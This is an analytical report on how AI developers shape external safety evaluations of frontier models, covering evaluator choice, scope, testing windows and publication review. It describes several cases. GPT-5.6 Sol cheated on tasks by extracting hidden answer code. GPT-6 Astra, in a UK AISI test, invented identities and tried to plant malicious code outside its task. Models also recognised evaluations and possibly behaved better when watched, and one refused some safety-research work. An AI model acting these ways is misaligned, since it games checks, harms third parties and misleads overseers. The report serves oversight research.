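# Developer control over external evaluations of frontier AI models

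## What is an external evaluation of a frontier model, and which parts can the developer control?

An external evaluation of a frontier AI model is a test of the model, or a check of the evidence about its safety, by people outside the company that developed it (the developer), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that is at most a year behind the best existing systems across a wide range of capability benchmarks. An unchanged model can therefore stop counting as frontier as better systems are released.

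Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who tests before release is testing a checkpoint, which may differ from the version the public later gets. The developer publishes a system card with the release, a long document that gives its own account of its testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) starts with training data, then covers disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), medical advice and bias before dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI's summaries of outside tests appear alongside its own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 begins its list of tests with those under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

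That policy is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on severe risks. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, described the usual procedure in its 2025 report on third-party assessment. The developer's staff first test whether a model crosses a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers further safeguards. If it does, they add the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The thresholds are defined in words and leave room for judgement. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. To reach Critical, it must enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI uses indicative scores to make the thresholds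 testable. For a set of 350 virology questions, it set the indicative score at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, scored 55.5%.

The developer thus writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. Brundage and colleagues object that a company cannot foresee everything its systems might do, and that its desire to ship puts its safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, and so have a stake in external evaluation, but developers make similar arguments. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". Anthropic gave a different reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said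 it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. There is some evidence that outside testing works. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

Some weaknesses of these tests have causes other than the developer's control over them. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Even an evaluator with unlimited time and access would face this difficulty.

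### Who the evaluators are

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI tests models for hacking ability, and it also checked GPT-5.6 Sol for signs that the model would sabotage safety research.

Among the nonprofits, METR is best known for its "time horizon", which measures how long a software task a model can complete on its own, based on the time the task takes a human. SecureBio works on catastrophic biological risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the research lab Transluce will examine what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. Commercial firms also do this work. Irregular tests models' offensive hacking abilities,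 Goodfire builds tools for inspecting the inside of a model, and the consultancy Accenture is now one of Anthropic's evaluators.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no compensation, but it accepts free access and model usage from the companies.

### What outsiders do

OpenAI distinguishes three forms of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about a capability. In 2025, such teams tested GPT-5 for long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Some outside teams could also read a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer, which might show signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

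In a methodology review, outsiders assess the developer's methods and run no new tests. OpenAI gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and over several weeks it showed outside reviewers the method and the results. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Its reason for preferring a review to an independent test was that few organisations outside the large companies have the infrastructure for experiments of this size. That reason is plausible, but the choice also meant that the reviewers worked from experiments OpenAI had run.

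In the third form, subject experts probe the model. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used their scores as one input to its own assessment of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

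The Frontier Model Forum sorts the same activities by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's work, which can involve re-running tests, examining whether a test measures what it should, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. METR (2026) did the last of these with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it received unredacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, notes that Claude had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests and that Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, which another benchmark run would not have revealed.

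Robustness, the Forum's second function, means testing a safety claim by methods other than the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI treats such attacks, or red teaming, as a separate activity. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, usually for its internal use. OpenAI's independent evaluations fit under robustness and its methodology reviews under confirmation, while expert probing is closest to supplementation. The boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, SecureBio supplied the virology questions on which OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI ran the test and chose the threshold. The Forum even allows the developer's own staff to do open-ended robustness work if they are sufficiently independent, so its definition does not guarantee that an outsider is involved.

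### From GPT-4 to the present

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, and concluded that the versions it tested could not. It had early access to Claude 2 later that year.

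Access then became scarce. As of 2024, there was no public sign that METR had received special access since the first half of 2023, and other evaluators seemed to have little. Google DeepMind had given the British institute limited access to a model. It had also given outside groups it chose access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, and let them turn off the safety filters. Developers pointed to practical obstacles. Anthropic, for example, said that its work with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff.

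METR's list of published evaluations has the same gap, with nothing between March 2023 and August 2024. By September 2026 it had added eleven reports made in partnership with developers, six of them in 2025. Partnership does not always mean access before release, since OpenAI released GPT-4o about three months before METR's report on it appeared. METR's growth is also not representative of the field. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, participation was voluntary, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to retest them.

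External evaluation picked up pace in 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work within the company.

### One evaluation, from invitation to system card

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is unusually well documented because both METR and the model's developer described it. In an external evaluation, a developer can decide who tests the model, which risk they examine, how long they have, which version they test and how much access they get. Afterwards, it can decide what the testers may publish, what the findings mean for its own thresholds, and how it cites them.

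OpenAI brought in several outside organisations for this model, which the system card lists by area: SecureBio for biology, Irregular and UK AISI for hacking, METR for AI self-improvement, Apollo for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and UK AISI again for alignment. The choice of evaluator largely determines the risk domain, but not entirely. METR chose to measure capability rather than alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. A developer's control over the choice of evaluator can also extend to individual team members. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, under its newer agreements, OpenAI often approves each member of the outside team.

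METR's report does not give the dates of its access. SecureBio, which tested the preceding model, GPT-5.5, reported having access from 2 to 9 April 2026.

OpenAI decided which version of the model METR (2026) could test and how much access to give, and it was fairly generous in this case. METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual refusals, both through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model that stays on the company's servers). It could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software, answers to a questionnaire about risk, benchmark scores, and information about internal incidents. OpenAI says its default access is narrower, covering models and information intended for the public or ready for production, with more where an evaluation requires it.

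METR's results were hard to use. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, meaning that the model would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence for the external evaluator's conclusion came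 from the developer.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its post before publication. METR described an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions because of the review. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still thought the arrangement was worthwhile and that it was very reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets.

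METR and OpenAI then interpreted the results. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI went further and placed the model below High, the lower of the two thresholds. METR's finding is consistent with that decision but does not show that the model is below High.

OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, thirteen days after METR's report. The card covers METR's work in one paragraph, which OpenAI labels as its own summary and links to the original. The paragraph includes the main difficulty, the high rate of cheating and METR's refusal to treat the measurement as robust. It omits the three estimates and METR's note on OpenAI's right to block publication. OpenAI also adds its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent.

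## Who decides which risks external evaluators examine?

Developers' safety frameworks commit them to external testing only conditionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording. Anthropic's policy provides for capability and alignment evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". OpenAI undertakes to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". None of these clauses specifies a risk that outsiders must examine or gives anyone except the developer the job of judging what is appropriate or feasible. A developer could therefore comply with all of them without asking outsiders to test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons.

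In practice, the developer sets the scope mostly by choosing whom to invite, since most evaluators specialise. If it invites neither METR nor anyone with similar skills, probably no outside evaluator will measure how well the model does AI research. Inviting UK AISI does less to determine which risks are examined than inviting most other evaluators, because the institute works in several domains.

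The contract can narrow the scope further. Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements forbid evaluators to use confidential information "other than to perform Services for OpenAI". Read literally, this means an evaluator testing a model's hacking skills would need OpenAI's agreement to follow up signs of deception it noticed in confidential transcripts. Another excerpt lets evaluators use their own results for research, subject to OpenAI's approval before publication, so the restriction may be looser in practice.

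### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for most of the outside tests, so readers can match the testers to the risks.

| Risk domain | Outside tester | What the tester examined |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio | Knowledge, multi-step biology tasks, and whether the safeguards refuse harmful requests |
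| Chemistry | None named | |
| Hacking | Irregular | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and long multi-step attacks |
| AI self-improvement | None named | |
| Alignment | UK AISI | Attacks on targets outside the assigned task, and sabotage of AI safety research |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | Falsifying or concealing information, in six test environments |
| Monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) | UK AISI | Ability to reason without a written chain of thought, and to control what the chain of thought contains |
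| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks | 1,810 selected attacks |
| Jailbreaks | Four unnamed firms | Attacks on the model and its safeguards together |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI names no outside tester for self-improvement or chemical threats. Its own capability tests for the first category also concentrate on biology, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results to classify the model for the whole category. OpenAI also names no outside tester for mental-health conversations, safety for users under 18, or factual errors, which fall outside the framework's categories.

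On 22 September OpenAI added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card. It treats both as High in biology and hacking, and names no outside evaluator for either.

Evaluators may have run tests that no public document reports. In its comments on Astra's monitorability, UK AISI mentions a monitoring method that it intends to use "during cyber evaluations", yet OpenAI reports no UK AISI results on hacking skill, so the institute may have run or planned tests that do not appear in the card. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its model evaluations. Astra is not on the list, but it covers only public reports.

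The table also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Google may divide the risks among external evaluators quite differently. METR's list of autonomous capability tests includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, that was carried out in partnership with Anthropic.

OpenAI named three outside evaluators of hacking for GPT-5.5 (Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI), two for GPT-5.6 Sol (Irregular and UK AISI), and only Irregular for Astra, which is much better at hacking than its predecessor. This apparent decline in scrutiny probably made no difference to Astra's rating, since OpenAI had already assigned its highest level and more outside testing could not have raised it. OpenAI's own tests also gave more alarming results than Irregular's. Astra broke into the official release of a widely used, hardened browser while OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to help, whereas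 Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The gap in AI self-improvement is more serious because OpenAI placed Astra below High in that category. If OpenAI underestimated the model, it released Astra without safeguards that it should have had. OpenAI based its judgement on five of its own tests. In one, Astra had to debug 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI states that this is still below its indicative threshold. METR had examined GPT-5.6 Sol in the same category about ten weeks earlier, but no outside assessment of Astra in this category has been published.

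### The scope rules of the gpt-oss review

A developer can also choose the evaluator and the domain, then limit the kinds of advice it will accept. METR recorded such limits in its 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI ran those tests to see whether a malicious user could bring the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to the High threshold in biology or hacking.

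OpenAI's guidelines limited recommendations to elicitation (getting the model to show the full extent of a dangerous capability) and additional evaluations and benchmarks. Each recommendation also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations (measures to reduce the danger), but OpenAI removed that category. METR still suggested one mitigation, which it marked as low priority and does not count among the recommendations OpenAI implemented.

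These limits excluded several large questions. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI's experiments covered biology, chemistry and hacking, but again not AI self-improvement. OpenAI also did not examine what could happen if someone with more resources than its imagined attacker obtained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

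The most important exclusion was the release decision, because a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The reviewers could help OpenAI estimate the danger more accurately, but they had no mandate to say whether it was acceptable.

Within its limits, the review was early and fairly well informed. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of its research paper, a detailed description of its retraining data, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of an existing model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. Their recommendations could still change the experiments on gpt-oss-120b itself, and OpenAI took them into account when it ran those experiments.

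METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional evaluations, one on mitigation, and three requests for other information. OpenAI said in the model card that it had adopted nine. METR counted eight: five on elicitation, two on evaluations, and one request for information. METR considered a recommendation about OpenAI's criteria for High capability only partially addressed, which may explain the difference.

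METR had marked six recommendations as urgent and classed five of those as implemented. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on it. OpenAI fixed faults in an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran all the models. It also added training examples that resembled the test more closely, to bring the retrained model nearer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

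Still, the count of nine out of 17 shows only how OpenAI responded to the kinds of advice it had asked for. A proposal that would have taken a month, or that concerned the release itself, was out of scope from the start and so had little chance of appearing among the 17. Within that scope, METR counts only two of its six proposed evaluations as implemented, compared with five of its seven proposals on elicitation. A short deadline may favour adjustments to existing experiments over new tests, although METR does not give this as the reason.

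### What payment changes

OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator on terms that never depend on the results, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI still decides which questions to pay for, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason not to argue too hard about the limits of the current evaluation. This is a reason for caution, though it does not show that any evaluator has yielded to OpenAI on scope.

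OpenAI says it has longstanding relationships with the kind of private firms that tried to jailbreak Astra, and that working on several launches lets testers learn its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. This is an advantage because a newcomer would spend part of the job learning the system. Repeat work also gives a firm a commercial reason to maintain the relationship.

OpenAI decided what counted as a finding in this work as well. The firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies are meant to block and that did not make the model worse at the task. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also ran its own searches, using the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and added mitigations for them. It does not state whether those jailbreaks would have met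 the criteria it set for the firms.

Because METR refuses payment, it should find it easier to turn down an assignment it considers too narrow. But METR uses the free access and model usage it gets from companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a developer's support would affect that work too.

METR can set the scope of an evaluation entirely by itself only when it needs nothing from the developer. It published three such evaluations in 2025, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen). It runs these evaluations after release, too late to influence the decision to release.

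### Does the case for agreed scope explain the gaps?

OpenAI argues that outside evaluation requires specialised expertise and stable funding, as well as the infrastructure it cited in the case of gpt-oss. If so, it makes sense to agree on the scope in advance, so that scarce evaluators spend their time where they can contribute most. Developers also know which results surprised them and which safeguards they are least sure of.

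OpenAI gives no reason in the card for the lack of an external test of AI self-improvement. Scarce expertise does not fully explain it, because METR had the expertise and had used it on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considered none of its estimates for that model robust, so it or OpenAI may have seen little point in repeating the measurement on a stronger model.

The infrastructure argument applies to only two of OpenAI's own five tests in this category. An outsider could hardly reproduce the debugging test, which uses OpenAI's internal experiments, or the test in which the model writes code for OpenAI's own hardware. An outside laboratory with a modest budget could run the other three. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. In another, it has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open model. The third consists of machine-learning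 competition problems. For the two tests that depend on internal material, OpenAI could have used a methodology review, the format it chose for gpt-oss and said it hoped to extend to cases where outsiders cannot run the tests themselves. It reports no such review for Astra's self-improvement tests.

OpenAI's claim that outside teams apply their own methods once the topic is settled is better supported. The alignment tests on Astra show how valuable that freedom can be. OpenAI had given its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish how Astra would behave in other settings.

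UK AISI built a different test, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra invented false identities, made helpful contributions to win trust, and tried to plant malicious code in software unrelated to its task. It showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

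An important weakness of the result is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. Even so, OpenAI's planted-target test alone would have given readers a more reassuring picture of the model.

SecureBio's work on Astra had a similar but smaller benefit. It included a test of evading biological screening, which has no equivalent in OpenAI's own list of biology evaluations. A version of Astra without the usual refusals produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on that test, although SecureBio's expert reviewers doubted the method would be practical.

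Evaluators have this freedom only after the developer has chosen the topic, so it doesn't extend to domains that no outsider was invited to examine. Evaluators can propose topics, as METR has done for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR wants to analyse developers' internal incidents and find out whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to find out whether AI agents inside a company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Those questions are about what happens inside the developer, so METR can answer them only if the developer agrees to open its systems and records.

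## How long do evaluators get, and what does a short window miss?

After a developer and an evaluator agree on a topic, the developer still decides when to hand over the model and when to release it. The access window between those dates is an upper limit on testing time, because an evaluator may start late or stop early to report its results. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR first received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR may have had access for four weeks, but METR says the evaluation took three weeks.

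The usual benchmark is 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as the minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get much less time.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access began | Reported testing time | Working days (approx.) |
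|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | A week before release | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | Three weeks | 15 |
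| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 4 November | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | Not stated | One week | 5 |
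| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | 6 |

Most of these figures come from miclchen, who compiled them with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the originals. The testing times for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card, and METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. Charnock and colleagues also give less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio gave the same dates for GPT-5.5. The figures for o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 are based on miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR's reports.

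The two figures for o3 describe the same work, which OpenAI counted as 15 days and METR as three weeks, so differences of a few days between rows may mean little. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI put the longest continuous outside access to o3 at more than two weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave its own figure as more than three weeks but would not name its evaluators. xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release.

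The longest reported testing time is three weeks, which is less than 20 working days, although METR's possible access to GPT-5 comes to about 20. Every window for an Anthropic model is eight days or shorter. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for GPT-5, then fell to two. These rows may not be typical, because many developers do not disclose how long outsiders had. For example, OpenAI's outside red teamers began work on GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch, but OpenAI did not state how long each of them had access. METR did not give the dates of its access to the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

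### What the time is for

An evaluator must first connect the model to its tests, usually through a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task. The choice of scaffold can greatly change the result. On one of its AI research tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. An evaluator with time for only one simple scaffold may therefore report a score well below what the model can achieve.

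The evaluator then has to find out why the model failed. METR read many of the failed attempts by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were broken or ambiguous. Removing seven of these tasks raised its estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. The model did worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's, but for infrastructure reasons METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks. None of this changed METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

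METR completed these checks in about two weeks, probably in part because it had developed the method for GPT-5. It did not assess whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, since a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the company. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify for several key assumptions, such as the assurance that no known evidence contradicted METR's main results.

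With less time, evaluators have had to be more cautious. METR found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities because small changes to the scaffold had produced large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

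A developer that wants to show a model is below a risk threshold needs an upper bound on what the model can do. A short test can show that a model is dangerous, since one success is enough, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right approach. Short tests can still find a lot. In one week, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of hacking challenges and had it assist human experts, and the work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

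Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use their existing tools to find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly estimate capabilities. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build special scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong. This assumes a fixed number of staff, so a larger team could make up for some of the lost time.

Unequal time limits can also distort comparisons between models. In a trial that Anthropic ran, experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, against 5.6 for those with the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the difference.

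Even government-backed evaluators qualify their results. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) called their findings on OpenAI's o1 preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a sign that the model was safe to release. One reason they gave was that testing methods were still changing quickly, a problem that a longer testing window would not have solved.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

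Repeat runs matter most for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. Suppose it does something dangerous in a fraction *f* of runs. A single run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *f*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, an evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs, but only an 18% chance in 200. It takes about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. An evaluator that never sees a behaviour in 200 runs can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 1.5% of runs.

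UK AISI saw 2 attacks in 500 runs of GPT-6 Astra under its stricter instructions. If that 0.4% is the true rate, an evaluator with time for only 100 runs would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one attack.

The same limit also applies to developers' own tests. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 through about 2,400 automated investigations, in which another model probes for bad behaviour. If a behaviour occurred in one investigation in 10,000, Anthropic would have a 21% chance of seeing it, according to the formula. Yet it would appear about 100 times in a million conversations of the same kind after release. Anthropic writes that its audit is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

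The formula is somewhat optimistic for tests like these. Anthropic used about 770 starting instructions and repeated each three times, so the runs were not fully independent, and 2,400 of them provided less evidence than 2,400 different situations would have. An evaluator also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs, which can mean reading long transcripts.

An evaluator can run many tests at once if it has enough computing power and the developer permits enough requests, so a longer window does not necessarily allow more runs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside evaluators had higher limits than ordinary customers but still had caps. If the cap is low, an extra week may help a lot, whereas an evaluator without a cap may finish its runs in a day and spend the rest of the window reading the results.

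The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If the model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, *f* may be close to zero during testing and much higher in real use. More runs of the same test would then only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. Apollo Research ran into this problem with Opus 4.6.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

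Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. It released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left at most eight full working days for testing. The system card does not state how long Apollo tested. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than the dates suggest.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It decided not to give a formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

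Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, where it gave Apollo's work its own section, wrote that the testing was inconclusive, and included a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. A less candid developer could have reported only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, which would have been true but misleading.

The more prominent parts of the document do not mention Apollo. In the abstract, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model," and a short section on third-party assessments near the end names only CAISI and UK AISI. Where Anthropic does describe Apollo's work, it does not say whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic considered delaying the release, so it is unclear whether the schedule forced Apollo's decision. The experiments might have taken months, in which case even 20 business days would have been too short.

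UK AISI did publish findings, after only three working days with an early version of the same model. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and saw no instances of sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI could measure such changes quickly because it ran the same kind of test on Opus 4.6 and two older models, whereas Apollo believed it needed new experiments.

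Apollo's and UK AISI's findings are hard to reconcile. Apollo saw the model mention evaluation frequently, while UK AISI saw it do so in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. The groups used different tests and possibly different checkpoints, which may explain the difference, but Anthropic reports both findings without comparing them.

UK AISI's other results support Apollo's caution. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but does not consistently reveal that it has noticed, so a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that it rarely notices. UK AISI also warned that the model might behave differently outside the test, or wait to sabotage research until it was confident that nobody would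 catch it.

Anthropic investigated the problem with tools that Apollo may not have had. It suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and repeated some of its evaluations. It concluded that this recognition may have modestly reduced bad behaviour, and that if Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often, it would behave only slightly worse. This evidence is useful, but its only public source is the developer, and Apollo felt unable to answer the same question in the time available.

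Some outside work continued after the release. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. The review came too late to inform the decision to release the model, but it could inform later decisions about it.

### The 2025 report on shortened testing at OpenAI

The length of testing became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Several outlets summarized the report, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Its report covered testing by OpenAI's staff as well as outside groups. The newspaper also reported that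 the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week to test, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless" and argued that more capable models required more caution. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the account the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

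The sources were anonymous, but the known dates of evaluators' access support part of what they said. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week, and OpenAI released the model less than two months before the newspaper's report. In its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI claimed to have conducted "extensive safety evaluations". That may fairly describe its internal work, but METR's testing was brief.

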